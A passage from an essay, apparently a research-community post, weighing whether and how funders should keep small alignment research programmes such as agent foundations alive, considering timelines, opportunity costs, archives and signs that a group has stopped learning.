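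There is also less time to rebuild, and money may not make up for it. If training a theorist takes five years and the answer is needed in three, no amount of spending will restore the field's expertise in time. D then changes from the cost of salaries to the full value of whatever the programme would have contributed. That value could be enormous or zero, which makes the formula much less useful.

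Timelines also affect which level to choose. The median answer in MIRI's 2023 poll would put artificial general intelligence in 2032. A student who began at the end of 2026 and needed five years of training would be ready about a year before then. On a three-year timeline, the same student would not be ready in time, so the money should go to people who already have the skills and to an archive that AI agents can read and test. Students are a better investment for a funder who expects a twenty-year timeline.

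AI may also reduce the penalty. If agents could rebuild most of agent foundations from its papers, as they assembled the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, D might fall by a factor of ten, and the limit with it. They would probably save more work on missing proofs than on choosing definitions. A funder unsure how much time is left, or how good AI will be at research, could start by paying for the archive and a few part-time experts, since both are useful on almost any timeline.

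### Other uses of the money, and groups that stop learning

Under the rule, a dollar of upkeep counts as a cost of exactly one dollar. If that dollar would do two dollars' worth of good elsewhere, the limit should be half as high. In August 2023, four donors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, another alignment research group, which has since merged with a larger effort and received a grant of $160 million. Keeping a minimal core would cost four times that first grant every year. Most new groups will achieve nothing comparable to Timaeus, but keeping a programme minimally alive should still be compared with funding an average new group, as well as with doing nothing.

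There is also a case for funding small programmes, because the effect of additional money matters more than the average effect of all the money spent. A sum that makes little difference to a large organisation may decide whether a small one exists. niplav, who read AFFINE's proposal and was thinking of applying to take part, would rather have seen another $200,000 go to the seminar than to the evaluator METR.

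Experienced researchers are scarcer than money. Three people who keep an old programme going could instead be helping ARC with the part of its agenda that few others understand, or testing safety methods that companies are about to use. Working on the old programme part-time leaves them some time for other work and keeps them in contact with people who don't share their assumptions.

That contact matters because a core can keep its salaries, meetings and students and still stop learning. Its members may keep refining the same theorems for the same few readers, and teach newcomers to value that work. Gusterson saw something like this among weapons scientists, who trained for longer as they made smaller advances. A funder supporting such a group would pay to preserve its mistakes along with its skills, and might also discourage outsiders from trying something else.

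The AFFINE proposal asked for newcomers who were decent team players and would not disrupt the group. Ngo objected that this was a bad way to select outstanding scientists and might exclude some of the most interesting candidates. plex answered that the organisers wanted to keep out people whose overconfidence blocks good conversation, but not those who disagree in order to find the truth. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, particularly for a small group whose members have agreed with each other for years.

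A funder could test whether a core is still learning by asking each year for a list of the ideas it has given up, with reasons, and an outsider's opinion of whether those reasons are good. The list would cost almost nothing and could go straight into the archive. Benson-Tilsen made a similar suggestion, that someone should get full credit for explaining a basic question, describing a long struggle with it, and saying why the obvious answers fail. He warned that even asking participants to present their work could push them towards whatever looks finished, and counting publications would be a poor test too. If a core gives up no ideas for three years, it has probably stopped testing them. The funder could then save most of what the core knows by paying its members to finish the archive before letting the programme lapse.
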